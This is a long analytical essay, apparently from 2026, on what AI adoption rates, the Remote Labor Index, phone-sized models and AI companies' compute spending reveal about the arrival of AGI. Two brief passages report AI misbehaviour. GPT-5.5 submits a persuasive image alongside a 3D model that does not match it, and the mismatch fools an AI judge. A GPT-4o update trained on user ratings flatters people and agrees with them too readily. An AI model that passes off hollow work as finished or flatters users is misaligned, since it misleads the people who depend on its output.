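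The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own electric motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This often required a new factory, and owners had little reason to build one before the old one wore out. Much of the productivity gain therefore came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. A company that gives its staff a chat assistant and changes nothing else is a little like a factory owner who switched to electricity but kept the old drive shafts.

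Patel and Byrnes have a good answer to this precedent. Unlike an electric motor, AGI could study a factory and propose a better layout, help plan its own introduction, write the training material and do the work that the old arrangement had left undone. The precedent is therefore a better guide to today's AI, which people have to build products around, than to AGI. Even so, AGI could not shorten a clinical trial that the law requires or make a manager trust it with the accounts.

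Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could tell from a laboratory test whether a system can do most jobs. They imagine a successor to o3, an OpenAI model of early 2025, that uses the same design but always finds the right web page and can run any code it downloads. It would beat people at chess, because it could download a chess engine, and it might satisfy some definitions of AGI. But it could not gain new skills from experience, and they expect it would fail badly at many real tasks. Like Bergmann and Downie, they add that permission matters as well as ability. They think AI can't replace a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients, and that people should refuse.

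These two sceptical positions weaken each other. If organisations take decades to adopt anything, we should expect modest revenue whether or not AI companies have built something close to AGI, so the revenue Patel cites is little evidence either way. If Patel is right that firms would quickly take on a human-like worker, then AI's present limits are real, but the economy will have little time to adjust once they disappear. Anyone reassured by both arguments is assuming that firms adopt AI quickly before AGI and slowly after it.

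Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between them. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that models equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could exist in one to two years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two (Fortune, 2026). He said this uncertainty is why Anthropic doesn't spend even more on computers, since a small mistake in timing could ruin the company. Because Amodei has an interest in AGI sounding close, his reluctance to bet everything on immediate revenue is stronger evidence than his predicted date.

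### What happens inside firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment*. The wording of the question didn't change, so it can't explain the rise. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in 2031.

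A count of firms gives a barber's shop the same weight as a bank and leaves out how much each one uses AI. Spending has grown much faster among heavy users. Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic had more than 1,500 customers spending at least $100,000 a year at the end of 2025 and 11,900 by the end of September 2026. All these firms could buy much the same models, so differences between models can't explain why some spend so much and most spend nothing. Possible reasons include friction and a lack of suitable work, since a barber has few tasks for a chat assistant.

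Heavy use does not guarantee a profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. As with the factory owners, the costs may be coming before the gains. It is equally possible that agents can't do the parts of the work that earn the money. McKinsey's figures, which are based on managers' reports about their own companies, don't show which explanation is correct.

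Programming is a clearer example of AI increasing activity more than output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported the study in September 2026.

Both numbers can be true if coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes up 36% of the work, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and other tasks take up the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77, of the original time. A team can then produce about 30% more releases, since 1/0.77 is about 1.3. Even if coding became instant, the team would produce only 56% more. The 36% is chosen to fit the results, and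 more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding, but the calculation shows how a large gain in one step can lead to a much smaller gain overall.

The other steps may be slow because AI does them badly, or because people haven't yet let it do them. But people's limited time for new apps probably explains the downloads, and neither better AI nor quicker adoption by software firms would give them more time.

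Anthropic's warning that lines of code overstate productivity applies even more to its latest figures. Mint, citing the company's filing, reports that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote 90% of contributions in September. A quarter earlier, the reported increase since 2024 was to eight times as much code for a typical engineer. Even allowing for the difference between a typical engineer and the average, it is hard to believe that useful work per engineer grew more than fivefold in three months. Revenue per employee, which depends on much besides code, rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million over a year.

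### The Remote Labor Index

A test can remove most of the friction by giving AI the work directly and measuring only whether the result is good enough. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to do this for freelance jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, and clients paid more than $140,000 for them.

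Each project has a client's brief, the accompanying files and the work a paid professional delivered. In one, the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, the freelancer had to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

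| Date | Best AI system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first two scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the ranking of November 10. They support Patel's diagnosis at the time he made it. In late 2025 the best agents failed on more than 95% of the projects, although they needed no manager's approval and no company had to reorganise for them. Missing ability was enough to explain why clients weren't handing over whole jobs then, but it explains much less now, under a year later.

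The rise overstates how much the models improved. By July, the testers were running each model in the best available agent software, with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. They had also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The latest jump also depends on a single model. The runners-up in November, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 21.3% and 20.8%.

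Human evaluators make the scores more trustworthy. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with people about older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI agents are still poor at operating the software needed to do this.

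The Center for AI Safety points out that the best score on the index has doubled about every three months. One more doubling would take the score to about 83%, and it can't double again after that. The Center has also suggested that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, but the index can't support a claim that broad. Welingelichte Kringen notes that it leaves out conversations with clients and jobs that last for months. Writing for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar criticism of the index and two other tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* Because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, Brand and Burnham would not take high scores as a sign that AI could automate whole professions.

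The index hardly tests the ability Patel considers missing. The brief and the files contain nearly everything the freelancer needed to know, so an agent can succeed without learning how a particular company works. The scores do count against another of his claims, that building skills into models in advance is a poor way to make them useful, because this has apparently been enough for about two-fifths of these projects.

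Cost may also limit use for now. The testers allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5, and clients had paid freelancers a median of $200 for the projects in the index. A client who still had to check the result, and would find it acceptable less than half the time, might well prefer the freelancer.

### Telling friction from missing ability

Low use can come from either cause, so the most useful evidence is from work where one of them is small. Programming has very little friction. A programmer can start using a new model the day it comes out, needs no licence, and can run the code to see whether it works. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei said coding was the fastest-growing use of AI, partly because the technology spreads so readily there. If friction were the main thing limiting AI, programming should be close to fully automated by now, and medicine and law should be far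 behind.

Programming has gone a long way in that direction. Agents improved sharply around December 2025, and Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about ninefold in the following ten months, driven largely by its coding agent. This strongly supports Patel's premise that firms quickly adopt AI that can do what they need, and offers little support for the idea that all technologies take decades to spread.

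But even with so little friction, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, by the company's own estimate. Some of that limit may be deliberate, since the company wants people to supervise, but much of it is probably due to the kind of missing ability that Patel described.

However, comparing programming with medicine has a flaw. People can check code quickly, which makes it easy both to adopt and to train models on. Medicine is harder in both respects, so if AI does less there, the reason may be the rules, or it may be that the models are worse at medicine.

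A fairer comparison, such as one between two kinds of translation, would keep the task the same and change only the rules. Many countries accept a foreign-language birth certificate only if a sworn translator has translated it, while a company can translate its product descriptions however it likes. A birth certificate is, if anything, easier to translate. If AI takes over product descriptions and sworn translators keep their work, the rules explain the difference. If people still do both, the models are probably not good enough. Comparing countries that license a profession with countries that don't would work the same way.

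Freelancers' clients can also adopt AI with little friction, because they hire for one job at a time and can try AI on the next without dismissing anybody. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 2.26 million contracts on the freelance site Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

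The 7% drop is small, but AI could do few whole jobs during that period. In early 2026 the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%. The two figures cover different mixes of work, so their similarity means little, but a small drop while AI's abilities were limited is what Patel would expect in a market with little friction. Clients also gave more weight to price, which suggests that they had begun to see freelancers as more interchangeable, perhaps because AI helps weaker ones produce similar work.

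The score then rose about tenfold between March and November 2026, after the last contracts in the study, which makes the next year of freelance data unusually informative. If limited ability was the main obstacle to adoption, demand for self-contained projects should fall much further within a few quarters. If demand barely falls, then habit or the work of explaining tasks and checking results is a bigger obstacle than Patel allows, even where adoption is easiest.

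The first signs are mixed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work, with larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. That finding would suit both companies, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork takes a share of what freelancers earn. Demand also shifts this way when automation makes one part of a job cheap and clients spend the savings on the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect people generally to move to tasks that AI can't yet do.

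Where AI is easy to adopt, people have started using new abilities within months, so limited use there is good evidence that no company is already selling AGI. It is not evidence about models that companies keep to themselves, and it is much weaker evidence about the next few years. AI took thirteen months to go from a score of 2.5% on the index in October 2025 to completing two-fifths of its projects, and someone looking at the first score could reasonably have expected that to take many years.

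## How far the models on a device trail the best ones

Models that run on a phone are far smaller than the ones behind the big chat assistants. A phone has too little memory to hold a frontier model, and its memory is too slow to run one at a useful speed. But small models keep improving, partly because developers use large models to train them.

### Memory and speed

A model's parameters normally have to sit in the device's working memory while the model runs. The space they take up is easy to calculate:

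gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A byte has eight bits, so the memory a model's parameters need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by 8. Apple's 2025 on-device model has about 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each, which take 0.75 GB. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters and needs about 525 GB even at 4 bits each. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, but Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take 900 GB at 4 bits each.

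Phones fall far short of that. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of language models on Android phones, points out that a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits needs more than 14 GB of memory, which is more than apps can use on most flagship phones. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagships from Samsung, Google and Motorola can run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, which take up 2 GB. Phone makers could add memory, but a shortage of memory chips has made that more expensive.

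The other limit is speed. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token the processor has to fetch every parameter it uses from memory, and on a phone the fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. This sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ gigabytes the memory delivers per second ÷ gigabytes read per token

Suppose a phone's memory delivers 60 GB per second. With a model of 3 billion parameters stored at 2 bits each, the phone has to read 0.75 GB for each token, so it can generate at most 80 tokens per second, which is faster than people read. At 16 bits per parameter, it would have to read 6 GB for each token and could generate only 10 per second. If the phone could hold a model with 525 GB of parameters and needed all of them for each token, one token would take almost nine seconds and a 500-token answer more than an hour.

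In many large models, called "mixtures of experts", most of the parameters are divided into separate groups, or experts, and the model uses only a few of these groups for each token. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, the imaginary phone would have to read only 11 GB per token, so it could produce about five tokens per second. But the next token may need different experts, so the phone would have to keep all 117.5 GB in fast memory, where it doesn't have enough room.

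A model also needs memory for the conversation, because it keeps intermediate results for every earlier token. Epoch AI worked out a memory budget for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 7 GB and overheads take another 2 GB, which leaves room for a model with about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Reasoning models write long workings before they answer, and some average 20,000 tokens. At that length the conversation takes about 16 GB, so the largest model that fits has about 25 billion parameters.

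### How developers make small models capable

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 different values, while a 2-bit parameter can take only four. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, the four values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the model multiplies them by a scaling factor. If the factor is 0.02, for instance, a parameter of 0.013 becomes 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01. Quantizing a model introduces billions of small errors like this one.

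Apple limits the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so that the parameters end up at values that still work when rounded. It then trains adapters, small sets of extra parameters that make up for some of the lost quality. Other developers give the most important parameters more bits. They identify these by running sample text through the model, and protecting as few as 1% of the model's parameters can noticeably reduce the errors, according to research that *Sustainability Is Not Linear* cites.

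*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* disputes claims that Apple's model uses 2 bits for every parameter. Apple reports using 2 bits for most parameters but 4 for those in the table that turns tokens into numbers, so the model is somewhat larger than 0.75 GB.

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Ordinary training text gives only one next word at each point, such as "stove" after "she put the kettle on the". The teacher gives a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 60% for "stove", 20% for "hob" and almost nothing for "piano". The small model learns to match all these probabilities, so it learns more from each sentence.

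Apple first trained its small model on about 14 trillion tokens. It then expanded a copy of that model into a larger teacher model with 64 experts and trained the teacher on another trillion tokens. Finally, it used the teacher to retrain the small model on the last tenth of the small model's data. Building the teacher this way cut the cost of training the teacher by 90%.

Fourteen trillion tokens is about 4,700 for each of the model's parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that about 20 tokens per parameter produced the most capable model for a fixed amount of training computation. A company that wants to run a model on hundreds of millions of phones has good reason to spend more on training to keep the model small. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by August 2025 developers were training recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on about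 20 times as much data per parameter as Chinchilla recommended.

A small model can also make up for its size by working longer on each answer. In one experiment, a version of Meta's Llama with 1 billion parameters outperformed the version with 8 billion by using tree search, which means trying several partial solutions and continuing with the most promising. On a phone, this extra work takes time and uses up the battery.

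When none of this is enough, the phone can send the request to a data centre. Apple's AFM 3 Cloud Pro, a server model for complex reasoning and tasks that require software tools, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* says an app can switch between the on-device model and cloud models such as Claude and Gemini within one session.

### What Apple and Google offer for phones

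In June 2026, Apple announced its current models, which it built with Google. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the same as its predecessor. AFM 3 Core Advanced, for Apple's most powerful devices, has 20 billion, which would take up 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

Apple stores the larger model in flash, the slower and roomier storage that also holds photos and apps, and the device copies into working memory only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that a request needs. Flash is too slow to load new experts for every token, so the model selects them when it processes the request and updates the selection only occasionally while generating the answer. This partly overcomes the memory limit, but the model still uses only a few billion parameters at a time.

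Apple's published scores come mostly from people comparing its new models with its old ones:

| Model and task | Preferred the new model | Preferred the old one |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud (server), text | 64.7% | 8.7% |

These results don't show how far the phone models trail the best ones. The server model improved more over its predecessor than AFM 3 Core did over its own, so the gap between the models on Apple's phones and those in its data centres may have grown. In its 2025 report, Apple claimed only that its small model matched or beat open models of comparable size, and it cautioned that the model was "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

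Google's Gemma 4 E4B, released in April 2026, is an open-weight model small enough for a phone. The investor Tunguz claims it matches GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 23 months earlier. His evidence is one test, HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The exercises have been public since 2021, so newer models may well have been trained on the answers.

Tunguz also calculates that the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o's score fell 450-fold. For a phone model with 4 billion parameters, that implies GPT-4o had 1.8 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, and 1.8 trillion is Epoch AI's figure for the original GPT-4, which was slower and more expensive to use. GPT-4o was probably smaller, so the reduction was probably less than 450-fold.

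### Measured lags

The best measurements of the lag are for machines larger than phones. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best that fit on a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500. The smaller models trailed by 6 to 12 months. The lag was about 7 months on two exams, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag may be longer in ordinary use than on exams.

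A flagship phone can run only models about a tenth the size of those that fit on that card. Epoch AI's data include one model of roughly that size, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025. It scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 11 months after a closed model (one that its developer doesn't let people download) first beat that score. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, it scored 52%, at least 17 months after closed models passed that score. Two tests of one model are thin evidence, but they suggest that the best phone models were then a year or more behind the best closed models.

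Anyone can download open-weight models, but the most capable ones need far more memory than a phone or gaming graphics card has, so their lag is separate from that of models on a device. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better.

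That is a generous definition of catching up, because an open-weight model can score lower as long as the difference could be due to chance. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The scores differed by an average of 8 points on its index of many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and AI companies don't always release their best models.

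Tunguz treats the two lags as one when he writes that people can run a model of frontier quality on a laptop within three to four months. That is close to the lag for open-weight models of any size, most of which are too large for a laptop.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking skills separately, to study how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a given ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag of leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was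 almost seven months older.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, as AISI had on the short tasks. But overall, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older. Later results don't show the hacking gap closing further. In October, Epoch AI placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best models on an index of hacking skills.

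| What trails the best closed models | Measured on | Lag | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on one gaming card | Four general measures | 6–12 months | August 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models of any size | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests overall | 6 months | July 2026 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models of any size | Hacking | 4–7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
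| Open-weight models of any size | Photos of furniture assembly | 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

### What a capable phone is evidence of

Models that run on a capable phone perform roughly as well as the best models did a year or more ago. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index rise by 14 points a year, so a lag of 17 months amounts to about 20 points. That is about the difference between the late 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

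*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on another index of AI performance, GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, with a score of 51. The 3.4 months measures how long open-weight models took to reach GPT-5.4's level, and by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

The lag also means that phones could keep improving after progress at the frontier had stopped. If every leading laboratory stopped building larger models tomorrow, engineers could still improve phones for the next year or two by distilling and compressing existing models. Phone buyers would also be slow to notice a sudden leap at the frontier. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautions that the lag it measured can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

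A forecaster who has seen test results for the best models can learn almost nothing more about how advanced AI is from a phone's abilities. She can learn more from them about how quickly developers are finding ways to do the same work with fewer resources.

### Ability per gigabyte

Frontier models improve partly because companies spend more and build bigger ones. A phone's memory grows slowly, so a phone model of a given size can improve only through better training or more of it. For example, graders comparing Apple's two 3-billion-parameter models, made a year apart, preferred the newer one about twice as often as the older. But Apple also trained the newer model on a much larger scale, so better methods don't account for all of the improvement.

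Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to measure the rate of this kind of progress in 2024. They tested reference models of different sizes to estimate how many parameters one would need to match a given model's performance. The model's density is that estimate divided by the number of parameters it actually has, so a model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. They found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three and a half months, which is about elevenfold growth in a year, and they named this trend the "densing law".

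Taken literally, this trend would bring frontier ability to a phone in about 28 months. Going from 1.05 trillion parameters to 4 billion means shrinking the model by a factor of about 260, which requires eight doublings of density. That estimate isn't far from the 23 months in Tunguz's example, although both rest on public tests.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rate is so high in general. Developers can tune small models to well-known tests, which raises the measured density without making the models as useful as the larger ones they appear to match. Some of the gain also comes from training small models on far more data, which takes more computation and can't continue indefinitely.

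A small model also has limited room for facts. The text of English Wikipedia fills about 20 GB even when compressed, so a model of 0.75 GB can't contain all of it. A phone can look facts up online, but then it relies on other computers. A small model can probably retain skills such as summarising a message much better than it can retain facts, which fits Apple's warning about using its model as a general chatbot.

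Efficiency has also improved quickly by other measures, though they track different things. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train could be matched a year later for about $170 million. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on difficult benchmarks has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper chips and economic forces contributed to that fall along with better methods, so it doesn't measure research progress alone.

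Gains this fast are some evidence that AGI will come sooner if computing power is the main obstacle, because a laboratory can get more out of the chips it already has. They matter much less if the main obstacle is an ability no current model has. If Patel is right that models can't learn on the job as people do, fitting the same model into a phone won't give it that ability.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the same gains twice. The best models' gain of 14 points a year already includes the effect of better methods, so a forecaster who has used that trend shouldn't move her date for artificial general intelligence again because the models on phones have improved. She would have reason to move it if progress sped up. In simulations, Epoch AI could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months from the best models' scores.

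## Whether mass use brings AGI nearer

The popularity of AI could bring AGI closer through the money and data that users supply, even if it is weak evidence of how close AGI is. But serving those users takes computing power that researchers could have used, so wide use can also slow research.

### Money for chips and data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta build many of the largest data centres. In January 2026 they planned at least $640 billion in capital spending for the year, on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By spring the plans had reached about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By October the total was as much as $740 billion.

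A subscription pays for these buildings indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so they spend revenue and investors' money on renting computing power under multi-year contracts. The cloud companies then buy chips and build data centers to meet those contracts. When the capacity opens, the AI company divides it between customers and researchers. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips its researchers use today depend on the revenue it expected when it signed the contracts.

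Anthropic's accounts show customers replacing investors as the main source of money for its research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. Serving customers, partners' fees and marketing took 98% of that, so investors had to pay for nearly all of the computing power used for training, research and internal use, which cost at least $1.2 billion. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion, and 66% of it, about $10.8 billion, was left after the same costs. Computing power for research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion in that period.

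Investors' money still matters for future development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. Backed by this money, the company has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of computing power. The five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in spring 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company will need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup the cost.

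OpenAI depends more on investors. It was on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). Its spending plans have also grown. In February it gave investors a target of around $600 billion for computing power by 2030, and a July presentation put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). The research firm Bernstein estimates that the contracts OpenAI has disclosed add up to about $614 billion by 2030 (杨, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, 2026). The July plan also assumes that annual revenue will rise from $36 billion to $350 billion.

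Investors can change their minds. When Alphabet reported third-quarter results in October, its shares fell almost 13% in a day, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash that quarter than they took in. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. The companies' customers seem more committed. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies in the summer planned to cut their AI budget.

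Popularity can even reduce the money available for research. Google's managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini assistant do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (in Russian). Search advertising has long paid for much of Google's research, so a free assistant that replaces searches could reduce the company's advertising revenue while adding to its spending on chips.

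The $740 billion isn't a budget for AGI either. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business. The leading AI laboratories, as Epoch AI points out, don't use much of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI's share grew in 2025.

### Customers and researchers share the chips

Serving users takes up chips that could run experiments. The split between the two differs a good deal from one company to another.

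| Company and period | Serving users | Research, training and internal use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about a quarter | about three-quarters | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 49% | at least 51% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 34% | at least 66% | Tom's Hardware |

For 2024, Epoch AI relied on figures OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. These figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. The Anthropic shares include an upper estimate for free users.

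The share of OpenAI's computing power used for research fell, but the amount grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres. OpenAI's total went from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If research's share for each year also held at the end of that year, the amount used for research went from about 290,000 to about 870,000. Without customers, OpenAI could have used all 1.7 million for research, but it could hardly have paid for that many.

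Free users reduce the money that mass use leaves for research. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power to serve everyone who used GPT-5, paying or not, cost about $4 billion, against revenue of about $6 billion. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in early 2026. The periods and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that fewer customers who pay for heavy use can fund more research than a huge free audience.

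Most research computing power goes to experiments, and the final training of a released model takes much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The top of all three ranges gives a cost of about $1.2 billion, compared with the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing power for research and training in 2024.

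Competition for customers can also shorten training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, probably because more training would have delayed the release. However, OpenAI's total spending on computing power for research was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

Dwarkesh Patel expects chips to become much more expensive as models improve, according to *Import AI 467*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Patel reasons that if one H100 could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. Chips would then be too expensive to use for short joke videos and would go to more valuable work, including research. Hardware that companies bought to serve the public could therefore speed up AI research later. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory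 chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

### What developers learn from users

When a user rephrases a request, presses the thumbs-down button or deletes suggested code, the AI company gets a sign that an answer failed. The company can look for common failures and write training material to fix them. It can also train the model directly on the ratings, reinforcing the kinds of answer that users prefer. Coding agents provide better information than chat because a program's tests pass or fail, and the company can often see whether the programmer kept the change.

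Ratings can mislead, though. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said the ratings had weakened another training signal that had limited flattery.

Dwarkesh Patel observed in December 2025 that the company with the most users had not pulled away from its rivals, as it should have if users' conversations were a decisive advantage. People had predicted a "flywheel", in which more users provide more data, which improves the model and so attracts more users. Yet the three leading companies kept overtaking each other every month or so. Patel suggests that poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering may spread each advance to the others.

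His observation is about which company is ahead, so it doesn't show whether the data speeds up all three. If conversations helped them equally, AGI would come sooner without any company gaining on the others.

AI companies' spending suggests that conversations with users are of limited help. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says the companies spend billions of dollars to have doctors, PhDs and other experts write questions with worked answers. They would have little reason to do so if free conversations contained the same material. Someone who asks a model for help usually doesn't know the answer, so the conversation may contain a good question but no reliable solution.

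Mass use would matter much more if models learned from their work as people do. Millidge imagines copies of a model doing different jobs and sending what they learn back to a central model, which combines it. Every new customer would then give the model more experience. Robotics may already be partly like this, since developers have to collect examples from many homes of tasks such as folding laundry and picking up dishes.

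### How video games helped

The clearest case of a consumer product speeding up AI is the graphics card, which people bought to play video games rather than to use AI. To draw a game, a computer must calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, and it can do much of this work in parallel. Graphics cards therefore contain large numbers of simple processors. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that can also run in parallel. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to program its cards for such work.

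In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network to recognise objects in 1.2 million photographs. The training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards that had gone on sale at about $500 each. The network, later called AlexNet, failed to include the right label among its five guesses for 15.3% of test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Many computer vision researchers soon switched to neural networks.

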